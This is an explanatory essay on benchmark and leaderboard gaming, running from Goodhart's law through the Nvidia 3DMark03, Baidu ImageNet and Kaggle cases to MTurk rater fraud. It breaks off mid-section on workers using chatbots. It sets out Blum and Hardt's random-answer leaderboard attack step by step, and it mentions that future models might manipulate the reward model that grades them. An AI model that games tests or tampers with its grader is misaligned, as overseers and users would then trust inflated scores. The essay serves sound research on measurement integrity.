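# How AI benchmarks, leaderboards and human ratings became targets for gaming as the stakes rose

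## What a cooperative measurement takes on trust, and what higher stakes change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most AI benchmarks began as tools made by researchers for other researchers, and their designers assumed that everyone taking part wanted an honest result. Investors, customers and governments now care about the scores, and some developers have found ways to raise them without improving their systems. Economists and social scientists had described the same problem with money supply figures, crime statistics and school tests decades before chatbot rankings existed.

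### The basic instruments

If a university group writes 200 arithmetic word problems, records the correct answers, and gives every AI system one point per correct answer, it has made a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, divides a benchmark into a dataset and a metric. The dataset must be distinct from the data that developers used for training, and the metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. The system with the best number is called the "state of the art".

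If the group then publishes a table with System A at 81 percent, System B at 78 and System C at 64, it has made a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores.

Much of what people want from an AI system can't be checked against an answer key. A rating pool instead combines the judgements of a group of people, paid or volunteer. Fifty people might each read two summaries of the same news article, without knowing which system wrote which, and pick the better one. If 31 pick the first, it wins with 62 percent of the votes. The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses votes like these from volunteers to rank language models.

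A held-out set consists of test items that the organisers keep from the developers. The university group could publish 100 of its problems for practice and keep the other 100 on its own computer, where it would run each system and report only the score. A system that had memorised the published problems would score higher on them than on the hidden ones, and the group could detect the memorising by comparing the two scores.

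### What the organisers do not check

A cooperative assumption is something a measurement takes on trust about its participants and does not check. Five of them recur in AI testing:

- Developers do not train their systems on the test questions.
- Developers report every attempt, and not only the best one.
- Raters answer sincerely.
- The tested system does not interfere with the grader, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct.
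- The evaluator has no interest in the result.

Outsiders have often had no way to check the first two. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 30 models, only nine of which came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the test. They also cite an examination of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, of which only four supplied scripts for reproducing the results and no more than ten gave repeated runs or a test of statistical significance. A reader of such a score could seldom tell whether it came from the first run or the best of many, though these figures don't prove that anyone took advantage of this.

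For a long time it was safe to assume that AI systems would not manipulate their grader, because they were not capable of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimised against a reward model, a program that stands in for the ideal judge of their answers. It excluded active manipulation of that program on the grounds that the models were not powerful enough to attempt it, but warned that later ones might be.

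Evaluators' interests are harder to keep out, because somebody has to pay for the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded the work and used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until that release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour invalidates the whole idea of evaluation, which seems too strong. Readers were relying on a promise that they could not check and did not know about, but Branford and Kraft cite no evidence that OpenAI broke it.

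Leaving all this unchecked was sensible enough in a small research community. Checking costs money, and a researcher who wants to know whether a new method works gains little from a false score. The incentive to inflate scores grows when other people use them to make decisions. Branford and Kraft list decision-makers choosing a product, operators and regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists reporting on progress among those who now rely on test results. Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, which gives some idea of what a good score is worth. Such spending is not gaming, which means raising a score without improving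 the ability it is meant to measure, because extra computation may really help a system solve the problems.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for a measure of the money supply they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to choose the one with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. That July, the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published his paper in 1976, lists it as the first reference to the law.

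In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his law "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He gave two reasons why it holds so widely. People subject to a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to show success, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The second reason applies directly to evaluators with an interest in the result.

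The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from evaluating social programmes. The more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably came first. His version is also broader, because it predicts damage to the activity as well as to the measurement.

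Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but two of his anecdotes closely resemble AI testing. In Chicago, officials took elaborate precautions to protect voting and almost none to protect the census, yet people trusted the census figures more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, while until recently little had depended on the census. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator caught them, they replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test.

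The wording that most people now quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is more absolute than either original, and probably too absolute. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and above all on how common very large gaps are. The extra pushing is useless for the goal in what they call the weak form of the law, and harmful in the strong form. Long-tailed distributions, in which very large gaps are less rare, favour the harmful outcome.

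### Four ways for a score and an ability to part

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can detach it from its goal. Three can occur when everyone involved is honest.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose models average 70 on a test, and luck contributes as much to the spread of their scores as ability does. If both follow the usual bell curve, the best guess is that a model scoring 80 has a true level of 75 and the other five points are luck. Choosing the top scorer therefore means selecting partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. It treats this type as the easiest to correct, since a statistician can discount high scores in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant insist that it affects every inexact measure. Both positions can hold, because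 the discount corrects the estimate on average but doesn't remove the noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes scores outside the range in which anyone had observed the link between measure and goal. A higher score on a mathematics test may track better mathematics fairly closely between 40 and 80 percent. But near 100 percent, many of the questions a system still misses may have wrong answers in the key, and it can gain those points only by reproducing the mistakes.

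In the causal type, somebody changes the score without changing the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking technique, after which the results of two tests agree less closely than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an AI example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a program that learns to judge quality may reward length, and a developer who optimises for its scores gets longer answers that are no better.

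Adversarial Goodhart is the only type that requires an opponent whose goals differ from those of the person measuring. The Texarkana contractors are a clear example. The classification depends more on who is measuring than on what anyone does. When a teacher alters the marks on a test, Manheim and Garrabrant class this as causal if the teacher ran the test for their own information, and as adversarial if the marks are used to judge the teacher. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that tunes a model to its own private test mainly misleads itself, while one that tunes a model to a public leaderboard misleads the leaderboard's readers.

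### What a reward for the score buys

Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases in which the measurer turns the other party into an opponent by attaching a reward to the measure, which gives that party a reason to pursue the score as well as its original goal. Economists had already studied such rewards for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage even where they have good measures of output. Their leading illustration is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores. The pay encourages work on the basic skills that the test covers, but draws attention away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test misses. If those matter enough, the best contract may contain no bonus. As an example of plain manipulation, they mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whose school caught her in 1989 giving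 pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

A small invented example in the same spirit puts numbers on the effect. A developer chooses an amount of ability, a, and an amount of gaming, g. The published score is a + g, and readers see only the total. Each point of ability earns the developer v, for instance from customers who find out by using the product. Each point of score earns w, from people who look only at the leaderboard. Ability costs 2a² and gaming costs g²/2, so every further point of either costs more than the last, and gaming is the cheaper of the two. The developer's net gain is

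va + w(a + g) − 2a² − g²/2.

Adding ability is worthwhile until its marginal cost, 4a, equals its marginal benefit, v + w, so a = (v + w)/4. The same reasoning for gaming gives g = w. With v fixed at 4, the results are as follows.

| Reward per point of score (w) | Ability (a) | Gaming (g) | Published score (a + g) | Gaming's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 44% |
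| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 67% |

When a high score earns no reward, nobody games it, and the cooperative assumption holds without enforcement. As the reward rises to 4, the published score grows sixfold while ability only doubles. The higher reward therefore produces some real improvement along with the false improvement, so evidence that a benchmark has become a target is not enough by itself to conclude that progress on it is fake.

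That comforting part depends on the assumed costs. The example treats the costs of ability and gaming as separate, as though different staff with different budgets did the two jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, all tasks draw on the same limited attention, so doing more of one raises the cost of the others. Adding a term of 1.5ag to the developer's costs has a similar effect. Ability then rises from 1 to 1.6 as w goes from 0 to 2.4, where gaming starts to be worthwhile. Beyond that point ability falls, to about 1.14 at w = 4 and zero at w = 8, while the published score rises throughout.

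### Inflated scores and changed rankings

Now suppose two developers compete under the original costs, with w = 4 for both. Developer A has v = 4 and builds an ability of 2. Developer B gains less from real quality, with v = 2, and builds an ability of 1.5. Both add 4 points through gaming, so A scores 6 on the leaderboard and B scores 5.5. Both scores are far too high, but the order and the half-point gap are correct. A customer who only wants the better system can still choose correctly from the leaderboard. Someone who needs to know whether either system exceeds a fixed level of ability, or how much the field has improved since last year, will get a badly wrong answer.

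Suppose instead that B can game the test with half the effort, perhaps because it has better access to it. B then adds 8 points, reaches 9.5 and takes first place with the weaker system. B also wins, by 5.5 to 2, if it adds only 4 points and A doesn't game. Unequal gaming misleads the customer too, and it penalises a developer who keeps to the cooperative assumptions.

Retesting the systems on fresh questions of equal difficulty can distinguish the two effects. If every system loses about the same number of points, gaming or accidental memorising may have inflated the scores, but the old ranking stands. If some systems lose far more than others, the old ranking is in doubt. On real leaderboards, first place is also worth much more than second, and each developer has to guess what the others will do. The example leaves out this pressure, which researchers studied using game theory in 2026.

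## Hardware tests and machine-learning competitions up to 2019

### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

Graphics card makers competed over benchmark scores well before AI companies did. In 2003, many reviewers and computer manufacturers judged a card by its score on 3DMark03, a Futuremark program that measured how fast the card could draw a fixed series of game-like scenes. Futuremark trusted each card's driver, the software the card's maker supplies to run it, to carry out the drawing commands as given.

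In an account reposted by Neowin, reviewers at the website ExtremeTech said they became suspicious when Nvidia's new GeForce FX 5900 Ultra was well ahead of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro on 3DMark03 but about level with it on a set of real games. Members of Futuremark's beta programme had a special version of the benchmark that let them steer the camera freely. When they moved the camera off its usual path, parts of the scenery looked wrong.

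Futuremark's *Audit Report*, published on 23 May 2003, found that certain Nvidia drivers contained eight mechanisms that detected parts of 3DMark03 and then, in most cases, did less work than the program required. In one scene the driver cut off the sky just outside the camera's normal view, which could not have helped anyone playing a game, because a player can turn the camera. It also replaced the code that drew the water with a version that needed less computation and produced a similar but not identical picture. In another scene it did not clear the previous frame, except in views where the leftovers would show.

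To confirm that the drivers were detecting the benchmark, Futuremark made trivial changes to its code, such as swapping two registers (the slots that hold intermediate values), which altered neither the picture nor the amount of work. The drivers no longer recognised the test, and the score of a system with the 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679. The audit calls this a 24.1 percent drop, but the old score was 24.1 percent higher than the new one, which makes the drop 19.4 percent.

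The same change lowered the ATI card's score by 1.9 percent. According to a trade-press article, *Nvidia cries foul as hand caught in cookie jar*, ATI said it had reordered instructions in one scene to suit its hardware, and promised to remove the reordering even though the picture stayed the same. Because one maker had gained about 24 percent and the other about 2 percent, the comparison between the cards was wrong as well as the scores.

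Futuremark released the altered code as a patch, build 330, and recommended using it with specific drivers, though later drivers might still detect the new build. TechSpot's *Futuremark disabling certain NVIDIA driver results* reports that Futuremark separately stopped publishing scores from three other Nvidia driver versions because it could not verify them.

The dispute ended on 2 June with a joint statement, reproduced in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003). Futuremark now called the driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat", and both companies said they wanted common rules for benchmarks. Neither company disputed the audit's measurements in the statement, and Futuremark kept the patch, so the new label is weak evidence about what the drivers did. Futuremark also had reasons to avoid a long fight, since hardware makers helped fund 3DMark by paying to join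 the beta programme, which Nvidia had left.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

Machine-learning researchers had used shared datasets as benchmarks since the 1980s, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021). One of the best known was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest in which programs had to name what each picture showed. The organisers kept the test answers on a server, and each team could upload its program's predictions for scoring twice a week.

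In a notice dated 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) said that new results in the contest often drew attention from industry and the popular press. The margins were small. The Register (2015) reported that the Chinese internet company Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58 percent, against 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft.

In the May notice, the ImageNet organisers added that one group had got round the weekly limit by opening several accounts. In a second notice, on 2 June, they named the group as a team from Baidu and said it had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers said they noticed the irregularities on 14 May. In their first notice, they wrote that the matter "was recently brought to our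 attention", without saying by whom.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked it not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months, because new work built on those results would have the same advantage. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. In a letter to staff, which survives as a repost on a web forum, Baidu said its own inquiry had found that the team's leader directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

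The organisers said extra submissions help a team in two ways. The team can pick the luckiest of many nearly identical programs, and it can use the test scores to guide its next round of research. The classification test had 100,000 images, so at an error rate of 4.6 percent, luck typically moves a score by about 0.07 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the luckiest of 200 equally good programs with independent errors would appear about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The real gain from picking the best was probably smaller, because versions of one program share many of their mistakes. The organisers called the advantage small but potentially significant.

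### How random guesses climb a leaderboard

Adaptive overfitting means fitting a system to a particular test set by repeatedly using the scores reported on it. Three months before the Baidu case became public, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how severe it can be in the setting of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle gives contestants the test questions without the answers. It scores every submission on one part of the test for the public leaderboard and uses the other part only at the end, to decide who wins.

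Blum and Hardt's attack requires no knowledge of the subject and doesn't use the questions. A slightly simplified version for a test with n yes-or-no items works as follows.

1. The attacker fills in k answer sheets at random and submits each one. A sheet gets half the items right on average, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 items that is about 1.6 percentage points.
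2. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the attacker reverses all its answers, which turns a score of 48 percent into 52. The average distance of a bell-curve quantity from its mean is √(2/π) standard deviations. The sheets are therefore now right on an average share of 1/2 + √(2/π)/(2√n) = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) of the items, or 51.3 percent when n is 1,000.
3. The attacker takes a majority vote of the k sheets on each item and submits the result. The correct answer gets k/√(2πn) more votes than half, on average, and the standard deviation of the vote count is about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives √(2k/πn).

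The expected accuracy on the public leaderboard is therefore

Φ(√(2k/πn)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For k = 400 and n = 1,000, the correct answer to each item gets about 205 of the 400 votes, with a standard deviation of 10. It is half a standard deviation clear of a tie, so the majority is right about 69 percent of the time. On fresh items the accuracy stays at 50 percent, because the attacker learned nothing about them.

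| Random sheets (k) | Public accuracy, 1,000 items | Public accuracy, 10,000 items | Accuracy on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 63% | 50% |

Submitting 400 random sheets and keeping the best would yield about 55 percent on 1,000 items. The vote does much better because it uses the small amount of information in every score. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, and its advantage also grows with √(k/n). They simulated it with 12,000 answers, using 4,000 for the public leaderboard. The public score improved steadily, while the result on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

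Kaggle's two defences were rounding scores and limiting how often a team could submit. Rounding to five decimal places does not stop the attack, which still works when scores are only accurate to about 1/√n, or 1.6 points for 4,000 items. The submission limit does slow it. At two a week, the 401 submissions in the example would take almost four years, though with 30 accounts they would take less than seven weeks.

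Blum and Hardt proved that the weakness existed but did not find that anyone had exploited it. The Baidu team was choosing among real programs. An honest researcher can also unintentionally carry out a mild form of the attack by making small changes and keeping only those that raise the test score.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm limits what teams can learn from each score. The organiser sets a step size, for instance one percentage point. When a submission beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a team sees the same number whether its new program does slightly better, slightly worse or far worse than its previous best.

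This hides most of the scores from the attacker. The i-th random sheet has a 1/i chance of beating all the earlier ones, so only six or seven of 400 sheets would be expected to set a record, and even fewer by a full step. The attacker can't tell whether any other sheet was slightly above or below half, information the majority vote depends on. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to use only the record-breaking sheets, and the Ladder's scores still showed only a small bias.

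With high probability, the best score on display differs from the true score of the team's best program so far by no more than a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This can be proved by counting the possible histories of feedback. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a team can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, which keeps the number of possible histories small. The organiser can then apply an ordinary statistical bound to all of them at once, whatever strategy the team follows.

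Under Kaggle's method, the possible error grows with √k, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. With 1,000 test items, the Ladder's bound grows by about 12 percent over the same range. But this is a worst-case bound and very loose on small tests. For k = 400 submissions and n = 1,000 items, the theorem guarantees only that the displayed score is within roughly 35 percentage points of the truth, so the simulation is better evidence for a test of that size. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k/n). In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later narrowed the gap between the Ladder's bound and this limit with a randomised version.

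To test whether a stricter leaderboard would hide real progress, Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step size by a significance test. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few statistically insignificant swaps among the top ten. The replay shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not that it was needed, because the contest had already shown little overfitting.

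The simplest version of the Ladder keeps one record per team, and Blum and Hardt acknowledged that it assumes nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If someone had 30 accounts, as the Baidu team did, the organiser would need about 30 times as much test data. Blum and Hardt's alternative keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard and doesn't need the assumption.

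*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) tackled the same problem for a researcher working alone. Its reusable holdout puts a program, Thresholdout, between the researcher and the held-out set. The researcher proposes a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both the training and held-out data. If the two values are close, say within 0.04, it returns the training value, and the researcher learns only that the result held up. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

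The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. Here the members are test items, so researchers learn too little about any single item to fit a model to it. The number of questions that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size. Researchers can therefore keep testing ideas almost indefinitely, unless they overfit so often that they reach the limit on failed checks.

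Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so there was no real pattern to find. Their simulated analyst followed a common and apparently careful routine. It picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each against 10,000 held-out examples, and combined those that passed. With 500 attributes, the resulting model scored over 63 percent on the held-out set, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04 of the true value. When the researchers added 20 weakly informative attributes, the analyst could still find a good model. The experiment is a better warning for ordinary research than the random answer sheets because the analyst was not trying to cheat.

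### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

These results implied that a decade of work on the same few test sets should have produced badly inflated scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories on which many researchers had tuned their models. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions to produce test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then compared how models from about ten years of research scored on the old and new test sets. For ImageNet, the old test set was the validation set, which had public answers and was used in most papers to both develop and test models.

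Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these examples from Recht and colleagues show.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
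| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A fall in accuracy could come from luck in the choice of new images, overfitting to the old ones, or a harder new test. Recht and colleagues ruled out luck, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. To separate the other two causes, they looked at how the fall varied between models. Later models resulted from more tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have affected them most, and each point gained on the old test should have corresponded to less than one point on the new. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points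 on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

A further experiment suggested that difficulty was the cause. For ImageNet, at least ten paid online workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the object in question. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, differing in how often workers had picked the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the old test for the set that matched the original most closely by this measure, and 2.1 points higher for the set of images picked most often. Selecting images by a different pick rate therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, without any gaming.

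The argument from the slopes is good but not conclusive. Recht and colleagues concede that they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that affects every model's score about equally. A harder test also spreads out models that had been bunched near 100 percent on the easier one, which could hide a modest amount of overfitting among the newest models. Still, the new tests show that the decade's progress was mostly real. The old scores overstated how well models would do on slightly different pictures, but they were a good guide to which model was better.

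### A hundred and twenty Kaggle contests

Kaggle's two-part tests allowed a cleaner comparison, because most contests split a single set of items at random into public and private parts, which should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had overfitted to the public items, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

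Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, and in most of them found little difference between public and private scores. The average gap was within two points and was as likely to favour one side as the other. Five contests had larger gaps. One of these had split its data non-randomly, and the others had very small tests, including one with 90 public items and one whose roughly 4,000 recordings came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which fits the arithmetic of the random-sheet attack.

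They then checked the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would do the most harm. The leaders' public scores were about one point too high in a contest on predicting insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, and too low by a similar amount in a speech recognition contest. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the leaders, though even a negligible gap is statistically detectable on test sets with hundreds of thousands of items. The researchers concluded that mild overfitting had probably occurred but had not changed the overall lessons of the contests.

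The study deliberately excluded changes in rank between the public and private leaderboards. When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, random noise alone can move a team many places. The study is therefore strong evidence against large inflation but weaker evidence about who deserved first place, which a fraction of a point may decide.

Roelofs and colleagues went further and questioned whether limits on reusing test sets make machine learning any more reliable. Their data can't settle that, because Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit and awarded prizes based on the private items, so contestants won nothing by gaming the public leaderboard. The study shows that ordinary repeated use did little damage under those rules, but it provides much less evidence about what determined contestants would do if prizes depended on the public score. Later work on automated tuning, in which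 a program tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best, also found less overfitting than theory allows. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports none in about 60 percent of the searches it examined.

### Why the period stayed mostly cooperative

The theory describes what an attacker could do, but most researchers were not attackers. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Such researchers ignore small differences, so they learn little about individual test items. Recht and colleagues later took up this explanation.

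Similarities among the models also limited the damage from reusing test sets. Researchers trained them by similar methods on the same data, and Recht and colleagues found that image models of the leading type made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. When models fail on the same images, luck has less effect on which one scores best than it would if their answers were random. ImageNet's 1,000 categories gave further protection, because a random guess is almost always wrong. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) showed in theory and experiment that overfitting becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows. Recht and colleagues could not say which of these explanations mattered most.

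Incentives probably mattered at least as much. In the contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied, making a better model was easier than overfitting to a large test. Image recognition was improving quickly, and a real improvement earned a publication as well as a score. Gaming alone earned little, and Kaggle's private test items removed much of that reward. A company with a record to announce, such as Baidu, had more reason to exceed the submission limits. Graphics-card makers had a similar incentive twelve years earlier, when a single score helped to sell their products.

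Hardt's work had explained how leaderboards could fail, but he still credits them with much of the field's success. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning".

Even Kaggle's hidden items relied on the unchecked assumption that contestants could not find the answers elsewhere. In a $10,000 contest meant to help shelter animals find homes, one team obtained test answers by copying data from a pet adoption website, and won. According to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, Kaggle later disqualified the team for obtaining the test data fraudulently and disguising what it had done. Neither a submission limit nor the Ladder would have stopped the team, because it did not need to learn the answers from its scores.

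## Paid raters and survey workers, 2018 to 2026

Unlike Kaggle, which could score its contestants against hidden answers, rating pools and opinion surveys usually have no answer key. The researchers and companies that pay for them therefore have to trust that the responses are sincere.

### How a paid pool works

On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a customer posts a small task at a fixed price, and workers who meet the customer's conditions, such as living in a certain country, can take it. The customer then approves the work and pays, or rejects it. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch run their own panels and vet the people they admit. AI companies often hire raters through data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the contractors.

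Customers test raters with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to choose the second option. They can also mix in tasks whose answers they already know, or measure how often raters agree. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers and pick the same winner in 80. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the 30 agreements beyond chance by the 50 that were possible, which gives 0.6.

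*The micro-task market for lemons* (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021) explains why these checks suit some tasks better than others. Amazon first built MTurk for its own simple classification jobs, which had right answers. Opinion questions have no right answers, so a researcher can rarely tell a sincere response from a careless one. A worker's approval record doesn't help much either. Rejecting work takes time and can bring the customer bad reviews on a site where workers rate customers, while approving a poor response costs a few cents. Many customers therefore approve everything in bulk, so careless workers keep good records.

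Payment per task rewards speed. Ahler and colleagues paid 60 cents for a survey they expected to take ten minutes, a rate of $3.60 an hour. A worker who clicked through it in four minutes would earn $9 an hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem with teachers' bonuses, which also reward the part of the work that is easy to count.

### The 2018 alarm on Mechanical Turk

On 7 August 2018, the researcher Max Hui Bai asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else had noticed a drop in quality on MTurk. According to *Amazon Turk woes*, a forum copy of a WIRED article, Bai had found nonsense answers to open-ended questions and groups of respondents with identical map coordinates, and had thrown out nearly half the data from the latest survey. The post drew 181 comments, and other researchers described similar data. Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, reported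 repeated coordinates in a survey of about 1,000 people.

Many researchers suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. TurkPrime, a company that sells tools for running MTurk studies, traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, which people can use to hide their location. The Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren’t the Bots You’re Looking For* reported that TurkPrime then released tools to block suspicious and duplicate locations.

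Ahler and colleagues ran their survey on 17 August, ten days after Bai's post. They collected 2,000 responses from workers who were supposed to be in the United States and had approval rates of at least 95 percent. Everyone they asked to take a test for telling people from programs passed. But 16 percent of the responses came from blacklisted internet addresses, which often belong to services that disguise a user's location, and 11 percent came from outside the country or from an address that appeared more than once. Some answers were also hard to believe, such as the roughly 5.5 percent of respondents who said they were deaf, more than 14 times the rate in the population.

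About a quarter of the responses looked untrustworthy, though some may have been honest, since two people in one household can share an address. When the researchers repeated the exercise in 2020, suspicious addresses had fallen by almost half, but insincere answering had tripled. In an experiment inside one of the 2020 surveys, poor responses reduced the measured effect by 28 percent. Detecting an effect that much smaller requires nearly twice as many respondents.

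Later evidence pointed to people more than bots as the source of bad data. *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) drew on four studies over five years and traced most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researchers showed problem respondents pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96 percent gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers also interviewed suspected bots by video and found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which profits when customers leave MTurk for vetted panels, so he has a financial interest in the finding. The video interviews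 still support it, because a bot can't easily appear in one.

### Workers who hand the task to a language model

Chatbots let workers submit good text with less effort. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how many workers used them around 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries. To find the machine-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an older study and summaries ChatGPT wrote for the same task.

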